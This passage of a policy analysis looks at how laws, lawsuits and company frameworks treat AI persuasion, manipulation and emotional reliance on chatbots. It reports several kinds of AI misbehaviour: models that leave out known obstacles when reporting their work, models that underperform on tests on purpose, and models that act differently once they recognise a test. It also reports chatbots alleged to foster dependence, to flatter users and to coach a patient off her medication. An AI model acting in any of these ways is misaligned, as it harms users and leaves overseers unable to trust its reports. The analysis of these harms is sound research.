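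Suppose one company promises in its framework not to release a model that out-argues expert persuaders until it can detect networks of fake accounts, while a second company's framework doesn't mention persuasion. If both release such a model without being able to detect these networks, California may have a case against the first company but has none against the second.

A company can also withdraw a promise by changing its framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification. OpenAI dropped persuasion five months before Newsom signed SB 53, so these requirements did not apply. If it had kept the category in the framework it follows under SB 53, releasing a model rated High for persuasion without the promised safeguards could have violated the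 law from January 2026.

A company can't escape its duties on biological weapons by deleting the word "biology" from its framework, because the law requires the framework to address catastrophic risks, which by definition include biological weapons. The company also must not make materially misleading statements about such risks. It can drop persuasion, however, because most of the dangers of persuasion fall outside the definition.

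OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a harder case because it does mention harmful manipulation. The penalty applies to breaches of a company's "own frontier AI framework", but the statute defines such a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could argue that anything else in the document is voluntary. The framework also has no graded levels for manipulation, so the state would struggle to identify a breach.

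Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of whether developers follow their stated protocols. The governor signed it on 6 July according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law firm Akerman points out that the law does not on its face let Illinois decide which models or outputs are good or bad. If a company's protocols omit persuasion, the auditor will have nothing to check on that subject.

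These laws therefore give a cautious company some reason to leave out risks it doesn't yet know how to handle, but not a very strong one, because the penalties are small. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large, and far less for OpenAI or Google. Lawmakers had cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

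### Rules for companion chatbots

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT probably falls within the definition, although OpenAI doesn't market it mainly as a companion.

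The operator of such a chatbot must tell users that it is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

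Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Under SB 53, by contrast, an injured person can't sue a developer for failing to follow its framework.

But SB 243 does little about reliance. If a man talks to a companion chatbot for four hours every night and has stopped seeing his friends, the law doesn't require the company to send him break reminders, because he is an adult. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which encourage people to keep coming back, but lawmakers removed that restriction. A company can therefore follow the law and still design its chatbot to be hard to leave.

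China regulates dependence more directly, through rules on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 told providers not to design services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. It required them to assess users' emotions and dependence, step in when they found signs of addiction, and show a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Providers of emotional companionship also had to let users leave easily. The final rules may differ in detail.

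On these points the draft comes closer than any of the American laws to addressing what OpenAI calls emotional reliance, because it requires providers to look at the user's condition as well as the chatbot's replies. But providers can assess dependence only by monitoring private conversations, and any detector will wrongly flag many healthy users.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some AI systems outright, and this part of the act has applied since 2 February 2025. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, four things must be true:

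- The system uses a technique of this kind.
- The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The article covers systems whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour, so a company can't defend itself just by saying it meant no harm. The article requires no minimum number of victims. According to the act's recitals, which explain its purpose, harm may build up over time. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

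Suppose a companion app tells a user who wants to cancel that it will be heartbroken without her, and she keeps paying. The app has used guilt to change her decision, but one more month's subscription is probably not significant harm. If the same technique kept a suicidal user from seeking help, the case for applying the ban would be much stronger. If the app was merely pleasant and always available, it would be hard to point to a manipulative technique, even if the user gave up all her friends. The ban therefore fits manipulation well but covers reliance only partly.

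A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching the duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, is €15 million or 3%. The EU thus attaches its heaviest fines to a ban that can protect a single user, whereas OpenAI applies its strictest procedures to the risk of mass casualties.

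### Is a chatbot a product?

Most lawsuits over chatbots in the United States rely on older law. If a court treats a chatbot as a product, an injured user can sue under strict liability, which requires showing that a defect caused the injury but not that the company was careless. A company has more defenses if it persuades the court that its chatbot is a service or a form of speech.

The best-known case on this question began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to a character on the company's companion app, Character.AI, and that the app was defective and lacked adequate warnings. Her claims included strict liability, negligence, deceptive trade practices and wrongful death.

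In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

That distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is plainly part of the app's design, but harder to apply to reliance. If a chatbot tells a lonely boy that nobody else understands him, his family could blame the design, because training made such a reply likely, while the company could say the family is really objecting to the words.

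The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused the boy's death. Judge Conway's order came early in the case, when a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and it doesn't bind other courts.

OpenAI is now contesting the same point in another Florida case, where three lawsuits blame ChatGPT for helping the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI argued in October that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and by 25 November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the new versions too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). No ruling on that request appears to have been reported by early December.

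### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after long conversations with ChatGPT. They claim strict liability, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death, and allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit, in which the company attributes any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT.

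In January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate the case with similar ones, so that one court can handle their shared questions while each family keeps its own claim. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) calls them the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases and reports that the judge paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13.

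The plaintiffs' motion discusses eight cases, five of them over deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The people who died were between 16 and 48 years old, and only two were minors. The motion presents only the plaintiffs' side, but if its allegations are right, break reminders for teenagers would not have reached most of these people.

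Later cases include one brought by Paul Hebert, who wrote a book on dependency and alleges that ChatGPT caused him psychological harm over several months in 2025. The news site Tech Observer reports that he filed his complaint in May 2026 as a related case. It is one of the clearer attempts by a survivor to win compensation for a gradual injury.

By December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused Adam Raine's death.

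### Promises as evidence

A company may still be legally responsible for a rule after moving it out of its catastrophic-risk framework. OpenAI now relies on its Model Spec to deal with manipulation, and another lawsuit shows how plaintiffs can use such a document against the company.

Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan that took her off her medication over about 25 days and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit and chose not to here, because users can't override the Model Spec's rule against reproducing copyrighted text, while its guidance on medical advice has lower authority. The allegations remain unproven. OpenAI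 called the death heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model.

The same argument could apply to manipulation or reliance. A family might cite the Model Spec's rule that a model should support users' real relationships, then show the court a conversation in which ChatGPT discouraged those relationships. Unlike breaking a framework under SB 53, breaking this rule would not be illegal in itself, but it could help show that OpenAI knew of a danger and could have prevented it.

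### The states' lawsuits

State governments have also sued, which they can do without representing an injured user. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children.

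The eight states cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models, and the way those models imitate human emotion, as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also mention promises that OpenAI allegedly broke, such as a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. This is a second way a promise outside any framework can create legal risk, since consumer law punishes companies for misleading the public.

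Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that the state wants at least $2.035 billion and bases that figure on the number of children there who use ChatGPT or have access to it. Oregon alleges that OpenAI deliberately gave ChatGPT features "designed to hook users". It also quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that people "rely on ChatGPT too much".

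Oregon alleges negligence and breaches of consumer law, and also claims that ChatGPT is a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole public shares, such as clean water or public health. States have made this claim against opioid manufacturers with mixed results, and in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment based on it.

These are unproven accusations. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described the October suits as allegations on 4 December. But such suits can change a company's conduct without a verdict. Meta settled similar claims about teenagers and social media in August 2026.

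### What each remedy can do

The table compares the main remedies.

| Remedy | Does someone have to be hurt first? | Who can use it | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | No | State officials | Published frameworks, incident reports and fines of up to $1 million or $3 million; audits in Illinois |
| SB 243 | For a private lawsuit, yes | People injured by a violation | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation, and court orders |
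| EU ban on manipulation | No, if significant harm is reasonably likely | Public authorities | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, and removal from the market |
| Injury lawsuit | Usually | The injured person or their family | Damages, and sometimes changes to the product |
| State lawsuit under consumer law | Not always | The state's attorney general | Penalties, and court-ordered changes |

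The catastrophic-risk laws act before harm occurs because some harms would be too large to compensate. No company could pay for a pandemic, and many of the people entitled to damages would be dead. Lawsuits work better for serious but limited injuries, since a court can examine what happened to one person and make the company pay. The prospect of paying also gives other companies a reason to be careful.

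The division is less neat than the table suggests, because a court can sometimes act before the worst has happened. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep blocking the account of a man who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the order was to last until a hearing in May. Besides money, the Raines' complaint seeks age checks, parental controls, automatic endings to conversations about self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. If they won all of that, their lawsuit would impose closer supervision on ChatGPT than any of the three state laws on catastrophic risk does.

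### A slow harm spread over many people

None of these remedies was designed for a harm that slightly worsens the lives of a million people. The catastrophic-risk laws exclude it because it doesn't happen in a single incident. Someone who has gradually lost touch with friends could in theory sue, but courts are often reluctant to award damages for emotional harm alone, and few lawyers would sue OpenAI over such a small sum.

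Causation is hard to prove even when the injury is grave. In a civil case, the plaintiff normally has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1% of attached users would attempt suicide in a given year without ChatGPT, and that attachment raises the rate to 1.17%. Of every 117 attempts, 100 would have happened anyway, so the chance that attachment caused any particular attempt would be about 15%, well below the 50% a plaintiff has to exceed.

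All 117 of those people could therefore lose in court if the statistics were their only evidence, even though ChatGPT would be responsible for 17 of the attempts. Chat logs can provide the missing evidence in some cases, for instance if they show that the chatbot discouraged someone from seeking help. They are less useful if the chatbot was kind throughout and the user stopped seeing other people.

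A state that sues under consumer law is in a better position. It can often win by showing that a company's claims or design were likely to mislead or harm the public, without proving what caused each injury. Penalties for each violation can add up even when each person has lost little. The state can also ask the court to order the company to change the product for everyone. This is probably the remedy best suited to emotional reliance among those now available in the United States.

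The weakness of the states' case is that its clearest claims concern what OpenAI said. If the company told parents plainly that some users become dependent on ChatGPT, it would be harder to accuse of deception, even though ChatGPT might be just as hard to stop using. The states would then have to show that the design itself was unfair or a public nuisance, which would require much better evidence of harm than researchers have produced. Rules that require a company to look for dependence, as China's draft did, avoid this difficulty because the duty applies before anyone has proved an injury.

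## Could a harm be handled under both regimes?

OpenAI already handles nuclear weapons under both regimes. They are a Research Category in its Preparedness Framework, so staff study how models might come to help someone build one. OpenAI also builds safeguards against dangerous questions about making these weapons and, as part of its ordinary safety process, tests how well its current models refuse them.

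A company could divide its work on persuasion and emotional reliance in a similar way. OpenAI and Google already have parts of such a system, but other parts have not been proposed in any published work.

### A threshold for manipulation and behaviour tests for reliance

A capability threshold suits manipulation better than reliance, because only manipulation clearly becomes more dangerous as models improve. A company could therefore use a threshold like Google's for manipulation and behaviour tests like OpenAI's for reliance.

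OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and its Frontier Governance Framework has no graded risk levels for it. OpenAI also calls most of its levels for loss of control exploratory, but it published three of those anyway. At the lowest level, a model deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios. At the highest level, nobody can reliably detect whether a model is evading human control. OpenAI could draft provisional levels for manipulation in the same way.

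No company appears to have proposed such levels, but a model might reach the lowest if it shifted opinions more than professional canvassers do, as recent models already can. It might reach the next if the effect lasted six months, or if people gave up something important to act on their new opinions. It might reach the highest if it could talk trained staff into breaking a security rule after someone had warned them about it.

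The main cost would be the experiments. Google DeepMind's study needed 10,101 participants, and OpenAI releases models too often to repeat a study of that size for each one. It could mostly rely on automation, as with its biology tests, using simulated listeners for each release and human volunteers perhaps once a year.

This division would work badly where the two harms combine. If a companion app started telling its most devoted users how to vote, a reliance test would measure their unhealthy attachment but not the political influence. A persuasion test would probably underestimate that influence, because its volunteers would be new to the chatbot, while these users have trusted it for months. Researchers would have to study persuasion among people who are already attached, which would be hard to do ethically.

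### Persuasion as a Research Category

Critics can accept that persuasion fails the criteria for tracking and still object to its absence from the Research Categories. Mowshowitz could "live with" OpenAI's decision to move nuclear and radiological risks to the Research Categories, because the company might still monitor them. He was "definitely not okay" with dropping persuasion entirely. He also reported that he had asked OpenAI's o3 model, and its answer was to bring persuasion back as at least a Research Category. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence, but OpenAI's definitions support the same conclusion.

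OpenAI can decline to track persuasion because it fails the criteria for tracking, but it can't leave persuasion out of the Research Categories for the same reason, since those categories exist for capabilities that fail the criteria. A capability in the Research Categories need only have the potential to "cause or contribute to severe harm". To exclude persuasion under that standard, OpenAI would have to argue that it could not even contribute to such harm. This would be difficult, because OpenAI's own description of long-range autonomy includes social engineering as a possible step in an attack.

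OpenAI did not break its rules, since the framework says only that it "may decide" to monitor a risk. But it treated similar cases differently. Although it said the threat models for long-range autonomy and for models that copy themselves were not yet mature enough for tracking, it made both Research Categories because they justified more research and might qualify for tracking later. The same reasoning seems to apply to persuasion.

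A Research Category can affect how OpenAI handles a model. For example, if a model might be underperforming on purpose in tests, OpenAI can respond by assuming a cautious upper limit for its abilities. OpenAI has not proposed a comparable response for persuasion, but one might apply to any model rated High or Critical in a Tracked Category. Staff would have to show that their safeguards would still work if someone used the model to talk an employee into making an exception.

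The idea has become more relevant as models have improved. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that GPT-6.2 Astra also meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An engineer who doesn't hear about an obstacle may approve something they would otherwise have stopped.

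OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* already describes tests of whether models conceal obstacles from users or misrepresent them. A persuasion category would therefore add most by covering outsiders who use a model to influence others.

The category would take few resources, but it would not stop a release by itself, and OpenAI could meet the category's requirements without telling the public much. Even a short summary would help replace the scale OpenAI abolished in 2025, if the summary used the same measure for each generation of models.

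### A minimum score for emotional reliance

OpenAI could promise not to release a chat model that scores below, say, 0.95 for emotional reliance. No developer or institute appears to have proposed such a rule, although OpenAI's 2025 promise to consider blocking launches over bad behaviour comes close. Based on the scores OpenAI first published, a minimum of 0.95 would have blocked GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Instant. No new model since has scored below 0.95 on the adult test.

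The rule would have to allow for chance, because a test uses only a sample of possible conversations. If a model's true score is *p* and the test has *n* independent conversations, the standard error of the measured score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a true score of 0.95 and 1,000 conversations, this is √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000), or about 0.0069. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way, so the model would score between 0.936 and 0.964 in about 95% of such tests.

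A fall of one point could therefore be due to chance. When staff compare two models, the margin of error for the difference rises to about 1.9 points because both scores are uncertain. GPT-5.1 Instant would have missed the minimum by half a point, which is too little to show that its true score was below 0.95.

The table shows how often a rule based only on the measured score would block models of different quality.

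| Model's true score | Chance of scoring below 0.95 with 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | Under 0.1% |
| 0.96 | About 5% |
| 0.95 | About 46% |
| 0.94 | About 90% |
| 0.93 | About 99% |

A larger test would reduce these errors. With 10,000 conversations, the margin falls to about 0.4 percentage points, and the rule would almost always block a model at 0.94 and pass one at 0.96. Extra conversations are fairly easy to run when software plays the user and grades the replies, but they would not correct a grader that applies the wrong standard for a good reply.

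A company could also get round the rule by testing repeatedly. A model with a true score of 0.94 has about a 10% chance of passing. If staff tested five slightly different versions, each on fresh conversations, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 41%. To prevent this, the rule would have to count every attempt or require a larger test after a failure.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what an evaluator wants and found they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. If the same is true of emotional reliance, the test is more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often they fail. OpenAI might then do better to require that a new model not score clearly worse than its predecessor on the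 same version of the test.

Under that rule, five successive models could each lose one point without any being clearly worse than the one before, yet the last would be five points below the original. Comparing each new model with the best earlier one would prevent this.

Either rule would give staff a reason to make ChatGPT colder. A model could pass by cutting short any conversation about loneliness, which might be worse for someone with nobody else to talk to. Clinicians would need to rate the quality of the replies as well.

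A low score could lead to a review instead of automatically blocking the release. OpenAI already responds to some bad results this way. After finding that the GPT-6.2 models had become easier to trick into breaking their rules, it changed when they refuse high-risk requests. If OpenAI published a minimum score for emotional reliance, outsiders could see when it owed them an explanation.

### Triggers based on use after release

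Pre-release tests can't detect attachment that takes months to develop, but a company could monitor for it after release and promise to act if it became more common. For example, OpenAI could commit to reviewing a model if the share of weekly users showing signs of attachment rose from 0.15%, its October 2025 estimate, to 0.20%. The 0.20% threshold is hypothetical, and OpenAI has published no such trigger.

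OpenAI's procedures could accommodate a trigger. When the company accepts a model's remaining risk under the Frontier Governance Framework, it records foreseeable conditions in which its reasons might no longer hold. A trigger would be one of these conditions with a numerical threshold. OpenAI also has an incident plan, under which staff assess problems that come to light through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. The company already prefers to monitor many manipulation risks after release, so it would be consistent to say which findings would make it act.

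With so many users, sampling error would be negligible compared with the effect of a change in the detector. If an update raised the share of healthy users the detector wrongly flags from 0.10% to 0.15%, it could set off the trigger without anyone becoming more attached. OpenAI would therefore have to run the old detector alongside the new one for a while.

The mix of users might also change. If a rival companion app closed and its customers moved to ChatGPT, the rate could rise even though ChatGPT had done nothing to cause it. OpenAI could solve this problem by randomly assigning a million users to stay on the old model for six months and another million to use the new one, then comparing the two groups at the end. If the true rates were 0.15% and 0.17%, the company would have roughly a 94% chance of detecting the difference.

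Such a trial could show whether a particular model makes attachment more common, a question the existing studies leave open. It could not show how either group would have fared without a chatbot. It would also keep some people on an older model that might be worse for them, and OpenAI would have to analyse private conversations for months.

The main drawback of any trigger is that people may already have been harmed by the time it goes off. With 1.2 billion weekly users, a rise in the share showing signs of attachment from 0.15% to 0.20% would mean another 600,000 people. The delay could be worse for political manipulation, since finding a campaign after an election would not change the result. Triggers therefore work better as a supplement to testing than as a replacement for it.

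### Outside assessors

Outside assessors could check whether a company's tests and monitoring work. But the four assessments that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 barely cover harm to users. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the initial assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". Ordinary users have no contact with a model at either stage.

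Only one of the four projects clearly mentions manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing some of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. Transluce does not mention emotional reliance. It can ask for more access, so it could request the emotional reliance test, but OpenAI may refuse. Transluce plans to report what it requested and what it received.

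This gap follows from OpenAI's priorities. In September, the company named four areas for outside assessment, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*: safety cases, critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities (chemical, biological, cyber and self-improvement) and serious misalignment incidents. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had similarly defined third-party assessments as checks on claims about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations".

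OpenAI has used outsiders more broadly before. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said its network of outside testers helped identify societal harms as well as cyber, biological and chemical threats. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies later that year were also outsiders, but they advised OpenAI and did not publish an independent assessment.

Even within their subjects, the new assessors have limited access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors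 can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

These limits would matter for harm to users. Before the failed GPT-4o update, the formal results looked good, and the best warning came from some testers who felt the model was slightly off. An assessor who saw only the scores would probably have missed this warning.

An assessment of emotional reliance could start by checking the automated grader. Clinicians could rate a random sample of replies without seeing the grader's ratings, and the assessor could publish how often the ratings matched. They could do the same for users whom OpenAI's detector had flagged as attached. A sample of 500 would show the share of wrong flags to within about four percentage points.

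The people the detector misses would be much harder to find. In the earlier example of a million users, it missed 150 of the 1,500 who were attached. To find ten of those 150, assessors would have to review the conversations of about 67,000 people whom the detector had not flagged, nearly all of them healthy. Software could do some of the reading, but it might miss the same people. OpenAI would also need strong privacy protections before it let outsiders do this review.

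Transluce and OpenAI plan to run a broader assessment in early 2027. They have not settled the details, so they could still add emotional reliance.
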